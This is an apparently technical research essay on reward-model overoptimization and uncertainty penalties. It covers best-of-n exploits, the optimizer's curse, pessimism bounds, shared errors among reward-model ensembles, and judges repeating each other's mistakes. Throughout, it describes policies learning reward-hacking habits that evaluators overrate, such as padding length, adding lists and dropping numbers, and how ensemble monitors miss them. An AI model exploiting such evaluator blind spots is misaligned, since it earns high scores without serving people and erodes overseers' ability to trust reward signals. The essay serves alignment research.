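Reinforcement learning also finds the exploits. With a KL penalty of weight τ = 1, exploits make up 8% of the optimized policy's outputs, and the average true reward is 0.7. Lowering the weight to τ = 0.5 raises their share to 75% and reduces the average true reward to −1.7.

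Model A's penalty makes no difference to any of this, because its u is constant.

We can also compare the two bounds on this population. With model A and λ = 2, the penalty removes 1 of the 8 points of error on each exploit, leaving a shortfall of 7. If we count only the shortfall on exploits, its mean over π0 is 0.007 and its root mean square is 0.22.

| n | Actual average after selection | Bound nε | Mean-square bound |
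| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 70 | 16 |

While exploits are still rare in the sample, nε is almost exact and the mean-square bound is several times too high. At n = 1,000, the mean-square bound is tighter. By n = 10,000, both bounds are far above 7, the highest value the average can take.

### A badly calibrated model that protects

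Model B has the same scores and errors but reports u = 0.05 on ordinary outputs and u = 2 on exploits. It is very badly calibrated. Its errors are ten times as large as u implies on ordinary outputs and four times as large on exploits, and its 95% intervals contain the true reward only 15.5% of the time.

With λ = 4, however, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each ordinary output and 8 from each exploit. This leaves an exploit with a penalized score of −3, so best-of-n almost never returns one. The average true reward of the chosen output is 1.5 at n = 10, 2.5 at n = 100 and 3.2 at n = 1,000. Without an effective penalty, the average at n = 1,000 was −0.7. The penalty is too weak at λ = 1, where an exploit still scores 3 and beats the best of 100 ordinary outputs about nine times in ten.

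Averaging over π0 can hide useful discrimination as well as poor calibration. Suppose a researcher measures how well u flags errors larger than 1 in either direction. Model A has an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Model B has 0.51, because 98% of these errors are on ordinary outputs, where its u can't tell good scores from bad. If the researcher measured only how well u flags exploits, model B would have a perfect 1.00.

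An uncertainty estimate that nobody has calibrated can also help in real experiments. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its squared prediction error as u. This error isn't in units of reward, so they rescaled both it and the rewards to mean 0 and variance 1. They tested best-of-n on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), with responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without a penalty, accuracy reached 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it was 81.1% at n = 512.

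This is weaker evidence than it looks that the penalty finds reward errors. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the response with the lowest u gave 80.3%. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning tasks, the same method gave 22.1% at n = 512, compared with 11.0% for the penalized reward and 1.7% for the reward alone. Much of the benefit may arise simply because typical responses are more often correct.

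In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) simulated a cleaner case with three options, the worst of which had by far the noisiest estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates and optimized a policy on each. Policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than random choice 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for policies that took it into account. But the simulation supplied the exact variance of each estimate, which no one has for a real reward model.

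They also trained ten reward models in the same way and found that the models' disagreement depends strongly on the input. With scores from 1 to 20, the variance of the score gap between the preferred and the rejected response averaged 2.37 for chat prompts and 0.09 for reasoning prompts. An ensemble's u therefore varies with the input, unlike model A's, but this result doesn't show whether it is high on exploits, as model B's is.

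### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a related problem in decision analysis, where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the option chosen for having the highest estimate, and j the one that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most that of j, so the overestimate of i is at least as large as the overestimate of j. The overestimate of j is zero on average because j doesn't depend on the estimates, so the overestimate of i must average zero or more.

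In an example from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, every option has a true value of 0 and the estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The average disappointment is 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks if the options' true values differ, because the chosen option is then more often the best one, or if the errors are positively correlated. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for options that differ. With three true values one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first calculated.

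A choice can turn out worse than predicted and still be a good one. A post on a statistics blog, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the problem is overestimating what the choice is worth. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and both have standard deviation 1. The best of 10 outputs then has an average predicted reward of 2.2 and an average true reward of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap widens, but true reward still rises, so choosing from more outputs still helps. Bell-curve noise of equal size everywhere can't produce the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. For that to happen, high scores have to be a sign of low true reward, as they are in the constructed population because of the exploits.

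### Why correct posterior means don't disappoint

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines the estimates with a prior, which describes how the true values vary before anyone has estimated them, and a model of how noisy the estimates are. This gives each option's posterior mean, the average true value given everything observed, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest posterior mean.

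If the prior and the noise model are correct, the disappointment disappears. The estimates determine the choice, and given them, the expected true value of the chosen option is by definition its posterior mean. This holds for every set of estimates, so it also holds on average, regardless of how many options there are or how one chooses among them.

In the example where the prior and the noise both have standard deviation 1, the posterior mean is half the estimate. Halving every estimate removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged. The choice can change if some estimates are noisier than others. With the same prior, an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4 has a posterior mean of 3/5 = 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with noise variance 0.25 has a posterior mean of 2/1.25 = 1.6. Here the correction works much like an uncertainty penalty, subtracting 2.4 from the first estimate and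 0.4 from the second. If r̂ were already a correct posterior mean, maximizing expected true reward would require no penalty.

A wrong prior can break the guarantee while leaving the average correct. If someone flips 1,000 fair coins ten times each and assumes that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, they will estimate each coin's chance of heads as (heads + 1)/12. The estimates will average about 0.5, which is correct. But the coin with the highest estimate will almost certainly have shown nine or ten heads, so its estimate will be 0.83 or 0.92 even though its true chance is 0.5. More flips per coin would reduce this error, and more coins would increase it.

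Model A fails in the same way on the constructed population. Someone who knew the population's make-up would conclude from a score of 5 that the output was almost certainly an exploit worth −3. Model A's score and uncertainty would be correct if all outputs were ordinary. Ordinary outputs make up 99.9% of what π0 produces, but only a minority of what best-of-1,000 returns.

Learned rewards violate the assumption that the model and the prior are correct. Ordinary training on comparisons finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices and specifies no realistic prior over what people might value. A Bayesian last layer has a prior only over the weights on a fixed set of features. If the true reward depends on something those features leave out, the prior excludes it and the posterior can't recover it. Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities that Smith and Winkler's remedy requires would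 come from. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) correct for the same bias in large-scale online experiments. They warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so after selection.

Even where researchers can measure the prior, the correction is only approximate. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small test set. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

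One experiment used a prior from separate pilot runs to predict how far the scores of rewrites accepted in the first round would overstate the gains. With 16 items, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points, and the actual figure was 9.1. The predictions were much less accurate for individual combinations of model and task. In one case the prediction was 5.9 points and the actual figure was 1.9, and in another they were 7.0 and 12.9, though each case rests on only a handful of accepted rewrites. Over whole runs, accepting rewrites by their posterior mean did no better than keeping whatever scored best.

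Hu and Tang could reduce their noise by adding test items, but scoring an exploit again with the same reward model gives the same error.

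## What does an uncertainty penalty need in order to work?

A penalty works if it cancels the reward model's errors on the outputs the optimized policy produces and subtracts little from the good outputs it could have produced instead. A short derivation turns these requirements into two quantities, neither of which is an average over held-out data.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let π be the policy with the highest average penalized score r̂ − λu, and let π′ be any policy to compare it with, such as one that always gives the best available output. Because r̂ = r* + e, the true reward of every output is

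r* = (r̂ − λu) + (λu − e).

Average this over π′ and over π, then subtract. The loss, meaning the true reward of π′ minus that of π, is the sum of three parts:

- the average of r̂ − λu over π′ minus its average over π
- the average of λu − e over π′
- the average of e − λu over π

The difference in penalized scores can't be positive, because no policy has a higher average penalized score than π. Dropping it gives

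loss ≤ (average of λu − e over π′) + (average of e − λu over π).

The average over π′ is the cost of caution. The average over π is at most the residual exploitation, which counts e − λu only where it is positive.

If the objective also includes a KL penalty with weight τ, the bound grows by at most τ · KL(π′ ‖ π0). Best-of-n maximizes only over the n outputs it draws, so the bound compares it with any other way of choosing among those n outputs.

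Suppose a policy can give one of three outputs:

| Output | r̂ | r* | e | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Good | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Taking the good output as the comparison, three values of λ give three different results:

| λ | Chosen output | Loss | Cost of caution | Residual exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Exploit | 2.5 | −0.38 | 3.25 |
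| 1 | Good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Dull | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

At λ = 0.25 the penalty is too weak to stop the exploit. At λ = 8 it stops the exploit but also takes 4 points off the good output's score, so the policy produces the dull output instead.

Low residual exploitation therefore requires λu to be at least as large as e on the outputs of π. These outputs depend on r̂, u and λ, so nobody can sample them before optimizing, and changing λ changes them. A low cost of caution requires λu to be small on good outputs. A developer could estimate this cost in advance from answers that experts have written or checked. If the reward model underrates those answers, the cost is positive even where u is zero.

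An uncertainty penalty has to be judged on both residual exploitation and the cost of caution. Model A, whose u is a constant 0.5, has no residual exploitation on the exploits at λ = 16, yet best-of-n returns them as often as it would without a penalty. The penalty takes 8 points off the exploits but raises the cost of caution by the same amount.

### The guarantee in offline reinforcement learning

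Offline reinforcement learning has a similar theory. Its estimates of the value of actions are least reliable where the recorded data contain few examples, so pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the uncertain estimates.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general bound for optimizing any substitute for the true objective. The optimizer needs only one good choice that the substitute doesn't underrate much, but a single large overestimate anywhere can ruin the result. The bound derived above is more precise because it uses the average overestimate over π instead of the largest one anywhere, but that average is unknown until after optimization.

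*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) splits the loss in nearly the same way, into errors on the learned policy's actions and errors on the best policy's actions. The first kind is harder to control because the policy and the errors come from the same data. In a simple version of the paper's example, ten options all have a true value of 0, and each label has noise with standard deviation 1. Nine options have 100 labels each, and the tenth has only one. The tenth has the highest average label 44% of the time, and when it does, it is overrated by about 0.9 on average. Subtracting 2/√(number of labels) from each estimate lowers the 44% to about 3%. A penalty suits this kind of error best because the error comes entirely from a shortage of labels, which u measures correctly.

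Their guarantee requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error for every situation and action at once, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the training data. For a single-step problem it follows directly from the split above. If |e| ≤ λu for every output, then e − λu is never positive and λu − e is at most 2λu, so

loss ≤ 2λ · (average of u over π′).

Only the uncertainty on the comparison policy's outputs remains. Any number of other outputs may be badly overrated, as long as u covers them all.

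In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee of the same form, including the factor of 2, for policies trained in a simulation fitted to the recorded data. For this guarantee to hold, u must bound the error in the simulated dynamics for every state and action.

Buckman and colleagues also studied partial penalties. If |e| ≤ u everywhere and λ is between 0 and 1, the loss is at most (1 + λ) times the average u over π′ plus (1 − λ) times the largest u of any output. With an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 6, the bound falls from 6.5 without a penalty to 3.75 at λ = 0.5 and 1.0 at λ = 1. Weakening the penalty never lowers this bound, because the largest u can't be below the average, though Buckman and colleagues remark that the best setting generally lies between the extremes.

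### Why calibration and ranking are different from a bound

Calibrated 95% intervals can miss the true reward on 5% of outputs. In the pessimism guarantee, a 5% failure probability means a 5% chance that the training data produce a u that misses on even one output. Even extensive held-out testing can hardly establish this. Finding no misses in 3,000 outputs from π0 rules out miss rates above 0.1% with about 95% confidence, but exploits at a rate of 0.1% were enough to ruin best-of-1,000 in the previous section.

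A bound also needn't rank outputs. Setting u to the largest possible error everywhere satisfies the guarantee, but the penalty then has no effect and the guaranteed loss is too large to be useful. Less extreme bounds can also be looser than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls bounds that depend only on the number of observations "overly pessimistic" compared with those that also use the observed variance. For rewards between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred observations give a u of roughly 0.1 using only the count and 0.01 using the variance as well, ignoring logarithmic factors.

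The guarantee is stronger than a penalty needs. Protection requires only e ≤ λu, not |e| ≤ λu, and only on the outputs the optimized policy produces. But nobody knows in advance which outputs those will be, so a proof has to cover every possible output.

### Why practical estimates carry no guarantee

Jin and colleagues proved that a particular u is a valid bound, but only for problems in which rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, and no one can guarantee that human judgments meet this condition. Their bound has the same form as the Bayesian last layer's √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with a multiplier that grows with the number of features. The reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained have 2,048 features, so a multiplier large enough for the proof to hold could make the penalty excessive. *RewardUQ* instead chose its multipliers partly by using calibration on validation data, which tests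 the uncertainty estimates only on average.

Ensembles don't have even a linear theorem to support them. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any of several dynamics models predicted. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they left λ as a setting to tune, larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it.

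The penalty still improved the average score on 11 of 12 simulated robot tasks, compared with the unpenalized method it was built on, though several differences were small relative to the variation between runs. In another task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle that the recorded data hardly covered, the penalized method scored 2,531 and the unpenalized one 14. An estimate without a guarantee can therefore be useful, but there is no way to know beforehand where it will fail.

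Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also note that the true model error is unknown in practice, so one can only attempt to bound it. They found that ensembles don't necessarily capture this error and instead used the distance to the nearest recorded examples, which is also an estimate.

In 2020, Buckman and colleagues wrote that the only valid uncertainty function anyone could compute for neural networks was the trivial one, which assigns the largest possible error to every action. They showed that using this function penalizes a policy for moving away from the one that collected the data. The KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect.

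### The penalized score is also a target

Subtracting λu from r̂ gives another imperfect score, equal to r* plus an error of e − λu. The policy optimizes this score just as hard as it would have optimized r̂. The new score is too high for outputs on which u understates the error.

Suppose the constructed population from the previous section also contains a second kind of exploit, which makes up one output in 100,000. These exploits have the same predicted reward of 5 and the same error of 8 as the original ones, but the low u of an ordinary output. Model B's penalty at λ = 4 removes the original exploits, so best-of-1,000 returns an exploit 1% of the time instead of 63%. But best-of-100,000 still returns an exploit 63% of the time, always of the second kind. Raising λ makes no difference, because the penalty takes the same amount off these exploits as off ordinary outputs.

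The penalty has made it safe to increase n a hundredfold, which may be all a developer needs. But a test at n = 1,000 would give little warning of what happens at n = 100,000. Once the penalty is applied, errors that were previously too rare to matter can dominate.

### One formula behind several penalties

So far u has been any number a method reports. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) instead start from a distribution p of rewards that an output might deserve, with mean μ and variance σ², and ask which single number should replace p.

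Imagine an opponent who may swap p for any other distribution Q in order to lower the reward, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The effective reward is the lowest value the opponent can reach:

minimum over Q of (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting it in, the quantity to minimize equals

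β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The KL divergence is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the effective reward is −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a bell curve, E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives μ − σ²/(2β), the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, these are the first two terms of a series whose next term is κ₃/(6β²), where κ₃ is the third central moment. κ₃ is negative when there is a long tail of low rewards.

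The familiar ensemble rules are special cases:

| Rule | How it arises | What it assumes about the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | β → ∞ | Uncertainty doesn't matter, because changing p costs the opponent too much |
| Minimum | β → 0 | It may be as bad as the lowest score, however many members disagree |
| Mean − λ × variance | The series cut after two terms | It follows roughly a bell curve, and λ can be set separately from β |

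Output A from the first section shows the error introduced by shortening the series. The three reward models scored output A at 2.0, 2.2 and 0.6, and output B at 1.4, 1.5 and 1.3. Variances here are calculated by dividing by the number of models.

| β | A, full formula | A, mean − variance/(2β) | B, full formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
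| 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.93 | 1.37 |

A wins at β = 10, where the opponent has little influence, and B wins at β = 1 and below. At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives A a score of −0.93, although no model scored it below 0.6. Hahami and colleagues point out the same failure in an ensemble of ten, but still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles because these can't estimate the later terms well. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

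Their table of rules doesn't include the standard deviation penalty, but it follows if the opponent has a fixed limit ρ on KL divergence instead of a penalty for it. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ down by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²), so the opponent can lower the mean by at most σ√(2ρ).

The variance penalty covers fewer standard deviations of error as σ shrinks. At β = 0.25, it is 2 on an output with σ = 1, enough to cover an error of two standard deviations. On an output with σ = 0.1, it is 0.02, enough to cover only a fifth of a standard deviation. A penalty of 2σ would cover two standard deviations on both outputs. So even if p is perfectly calibrated, the variance penalty doesn't provide the bound that the pessimism guarantee requires, because it is too small where the reported uncertainty is low.

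The formula also doesn't prove that uncertainty should lower a reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a second version by treating policy optimization as Bayesian inference, and for a bell curve this version raises the reward by σ²/(2β). If p is right, maximizing the expected reward requires no penalty, just as a correct posterior mean requires none. The penalty in the first version comes from the opponent, who represents the suspicion that p is wrong.

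But the opponent can only shift probability among rewards that p already allows. The three models scored output C at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, so its effective reward is between 2.0 and 2.1 at every β, although its true reward is 0.5. The paper acknowledges that the effective reward is only as informative as p. It adds that a freely tuned λ may have been compensating for poor calibration, and that λ could no longer do so if it were fixed at 1/(2β).

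### When good ranking isn't enough

In the three-output example, u ranks the errors perfectly, yet the policy chooses the wrong output at two of the three values of λ. The policy prefers the good output to the exploit only if λ times their difference in u exceeds their difference in r̂. It prefers the good output to the dull one only if λ times the difference in u between those two is less than their difference in r̂. In the example, λ must therefore be between 1/2.5 = 0.4 and 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7.

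Sometimes no λ works, even when u ranks the outputs perfectly by error. Suppose the predicted rewards of the exploit, the good output and the dull output are still 5, 4 and 2, with errors of 4, 1 and 0, so that the good output's true reward is 3. If u is 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, the good output beats the exploit only when λ is above 5, and beats the dull output only when λ is below 2.2. As λ increases, the policy switches directly from the exploit to the dull output and never chooses the good one.

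A penalty can also do harm when u is calibrated and ranks errors perfectly by size. Suppose familiar answers to a hard question have a predicted and true reward of 1, with u = 0. Unfamiliar answers have a predicted reward of 3, with u = 2. Half of them have a true reward of 5 and half have a true reward of 1, so u equals the size of every error. With any λ above 1, the policy gives only familiar answers and earns 1. If it ignored u, it would earn 3 on average. Residual exploitation is zero, and all of the loss comes from caution. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general property of pessimistic methods, which avoid poorly covered regions even if the true value there might be high. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the overrated answers could be.

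Banerjee and colleagues tested a variance penalty in simulations where they knew every variance exactly. The policy started with equal probabilities over 50 to 1,000 options. The researchers drew noisy reward estimates, took a small optimization step, and counted how often the step failed to raise the policy's true reward.

| Method | 50 options | 1,000 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 16.3% | 18.5% |
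| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 29.1% | 19.7% |
| Smaller steps for options with high variance | 5.5% | 5.8% |

With 50 options, the penalty at λ = 1 ranged from 0.1 to 5, while the true rewards were typically about 0.14 in size. The penalty therefore pushed the policy toward low-variance options whether or not they were good. The same variances were useful when they set how far the policy moved on each estimate. Each figure averages only ten random set-ups. The steps were also too small for the policy to concentrate on the most overrated option, which is the behavior a penalty is meant to prevent.

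In the same paper, the pattern also appeared when reinforcement learning pushed a 7-billion-parameter language model further. The model ended up worse than it started in 28 to 64% of runs without a penalty and 27 to 62% with λ = 0.1, depending on how far the policy could move. Dividing rewards by their estimated variance reduced this to between 5 and 7%. None of the language-model runs used a larger λ, so the penalty may have been too weak.

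## Why can uncertainty be low on exactly the outputs that are exploited?

In the constructed population, model A failed because its u was the same on exploits as on ordinary outputs, whereas model B's was higher on exploits. Real uncertainty estimates vary from output to output, but they can still be low on exploits, for two reasons. The members of an ensemble may all make the same error, in which case they agree and u is low. Or the uncertainty formula may assume a shape for the reward that the true reward doesn't have, in which case u can be small where r̂ is badly wrong.

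### Errors that the models share

Suppose J reward models score the same output on a common scale. Model j's score is r* + c + d_j, where r* is the true reward, c is the error that all the models share, and d_j is the rest of model j's error. The ensemble's mean score is then r* + c + d̄, where d̄ is the average of the d_j. Model j's score differs from this mean by d_j − d̄, so the disagreement between the models does not depend on c, even though the mean's error, c + d̄, includes all of c.

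In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab give formulas for both quantities. Assume that each model's error has mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared deviation of the scores from their mean. The first formula comes from adding up the J variances and the J(J − 1) covariances and dividing by J². The two quantities always sum to σ². As the errors become more alike, variance moves out of the disagreement and into the error of the mean.

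For four models with σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Independent models that would do as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.1 |

If ρ were the same for every output, a larger λ could make up for the low disagreement. But suppose ρ is 0.5 for ordinary outputs and 0.9 for outputs with some feature that all the models score too highly. The typical error of the mean rises from 0.79 to 0.96, while the typical u falls from 0.61 to 0.27, so the penalty is smaller for the outputs with larger errors. Adding models hardly helps, since going from four to a hundred at ρ = 0.9 only lowers the variance of the mean's error from 0.925 to 0.901.

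Low correlation isn't sufficient either. If c and the d_j follow bell curves with the same spread for every output, the disagreement is statistically independent of the mean's error, even at ρ = 0, because the mean and variance of a sample from a bell curve are independent. A penalty on disagreement would then subtract amounts unrelated to that error. The penalty is useful only if the d_j are more spread out on some outputs than on others and the mean's error is larger on those same outputs.

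Selection exploits whatever error remains in the mean. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the best of K outputs is overrated on average by at most √(2v log K) plus any offset shared by all outputs for the prompt, where v is the variance of the mean's error. Without that offset, the bound for K = 32 is 1.3 at ρ = 0, 2.1 at ρ = 0.5 and 2.5 at ρ = 0.9. The bound is loose, and the actual overrating never exceeded 56% of it in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with bell-curve errors.

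They also measured the errors of real reward models, using a held-out model from another family as the reference for quality. A panel of four reward models, built on three different base models, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because noise in the reference looks like an error that all four share.

### Why scores alone can't reveal shared error

Could a cleverer statistic than the standard deviation detect c from the scores? Afrin and Shihab prove that none can. Take any function h of the output that averages zero over the outputs of a prompt. Now imagine a second world in which the true reward is r* + h and every model's error is e_j − h. In this world model j's score is

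(r* + h) + (e_j − h) = r* + e_j,

exactly as before. All the scores are the same in both worlds, so anything computed from them is the same too, including the disagreement. But the shared errors differ by h, which can be as large as we like. The condition that h averages zero only keeps the errors centred, so it costs nothing.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, and every reward model in the ensemble scores the long one 2 and the short one 0. In one case, those scores are the true rewards. In another, h is −2 for the long answer and +2 for the short one, so the true rewards are 0 and 2. The ensemble ranks the long answer higher with zero disagreement in both cases, even though the short answer is better in the second.

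The second world may be implausible, but we can't tell that from the scores alone. We need outside information, such as a verifier, fresh human labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise. The models' training labels are also outside information. They limit h on outputs like the labelled ones, but constrain it little on the unusual outputs that optimization reaches.

### Six ways to combine five judges

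If reward models share much of their error, the rule for combining their scores should matter little. Afrin and Shihab tested this on grade-school maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, five reward models scored them, and each of six rules picked one answer. The researchers tuned the rules on one set of problems and tested them on 120 others.

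| Rule | Correct answers picked | Correct answers missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single judge | 7.5% | 29.2% |
| CARE (models the judges' shared biases) | 9.2% | 27.5% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Minimum | 10.8% | 25.8% |
| Uncertainty penalty | 10.8% | 25.8% |
| Weights based on error covariances | 10.8% | 25.8% |

The second column is the share of problems on which the rule chose a right answer. The third is the share on which a right answer was available but the rule chose a wrong one. No rule clearly beat the plain mean. The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem.

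The test was too small to rule out a useful gain. For the weighted rules, the 95% interval for the advantage over the mean ran from −1.7 to +4.2 percentage points. The language model was also very weak, with only about 3% of its answers correct. Using several judges helped a little. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did, and they overrated the chosen answers less. But among the six rules, only the covariance weights avoided overrating the chosen answers more than the plain mean did, so the uncertainty penalty didn't reduce the overrating it is meant to remove.

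### Twenty-five reward models per task

The main historical demonstration of shared error is a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which measured how much reward models differ when only the random seed changes. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed set each copy's initial weights and sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

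On held-out data, the 25 models were nearly interchangeable. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences emerged under optimization. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those choices 2.63 on average, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them 2.35. Comparing only models that share a pretraining seed would therefore show an overrating of 0.25, less than half the 0.53 found by comparing models with different pretraining seeds. Even the larger figure leaves out any error common to all 25 models.

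Next came ensembles of five. In some the members had different pretraining seeds, and in others they shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. A larger T5 reward model judged how often the chosen output beat one from the starting policy:

| Scoring rule, largest models | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful answers, best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
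| Mean, five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation, five pretraining seeds | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum, five pretraining seeds | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed, as one would expect if pretraining causes many of the shared errors. Gleave and Irving suspected this in 2022, after their ensembles gave disappointing results. But the gain came from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation made no real difference on summaries and lowered results on helpful answers by about two points. It did slightly better only on summaries with the smallest models, at 73.1% compared with 72.1%.

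Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. This growing disagreement is encouraging for an uncertainty penalty, since the uncertainty estimate u should rise as the policy's outputs become less like the reward models' training data.

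Disagreement among the reward models didn't rise enough to prevent overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models and scored the resulting summaries with a larger evaluation model. The score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 when the policy was optimized against a single reward model, from −0.37 to −0.82 for the mean of five models with different pretraining seeds, and from −0.33 to −0.96 for that mean minus the standard deviation. With larger reward models, the score showed no such fall for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. But the evaluation model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and an evaluation by a separate language model that wasn't trained on those data showed more overoptimization.

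The policies also developed habits that no ensemble prevented. The researchers identified five by hand:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of the helpful-assistant responses in the preference data, and were no more common among the preferred responses than the rejected ones. After training they appeared in about 50% of the answers of the policy that optimized the ensemble. The same happened for three of the policies that optimized a single member.
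- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- The longest passage copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
- Those news summaries also contained fewer numbers, which makes a summary less specific and harder to get wrong.

The way disagreement was measured may partly explain how the models can disagree more and more while rewarding the same habits. The rank correlation compared five summaries from the same policy. If all five are too long, a shared bias toward length raises all their scores and hardly affects their order. The models' rankings of a policy's current outputs can therefore diverge while every model scores the whole batch too high.

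Eisenstein and colleagues argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

The members of many current ensembles, including several that *RewardUQ* lists, have even more in common than these did because they share one large network. They therefore also share any errors in the features that network computes.

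### Different kinds of judges, same mistakes

Changing a model's architecture might give more independent errors than changing its seed. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this in September and October 2026 with judges that grade a text against a rubric, a list of criteria. Developers also use such judges to provide training rewards. Two of the judges, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which read a text and return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing anything. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were language models that reason before they answer. All five graded the same 5,003 combinations of text and criterion, which humans had also graded.

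The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers in each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all, and looked up the language models' verdicts on the same texts. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, an estimated 50.3% would have done so, based on how often each language model gives that same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human grade. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors also repeated most of these errors, 94.8% of the time for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

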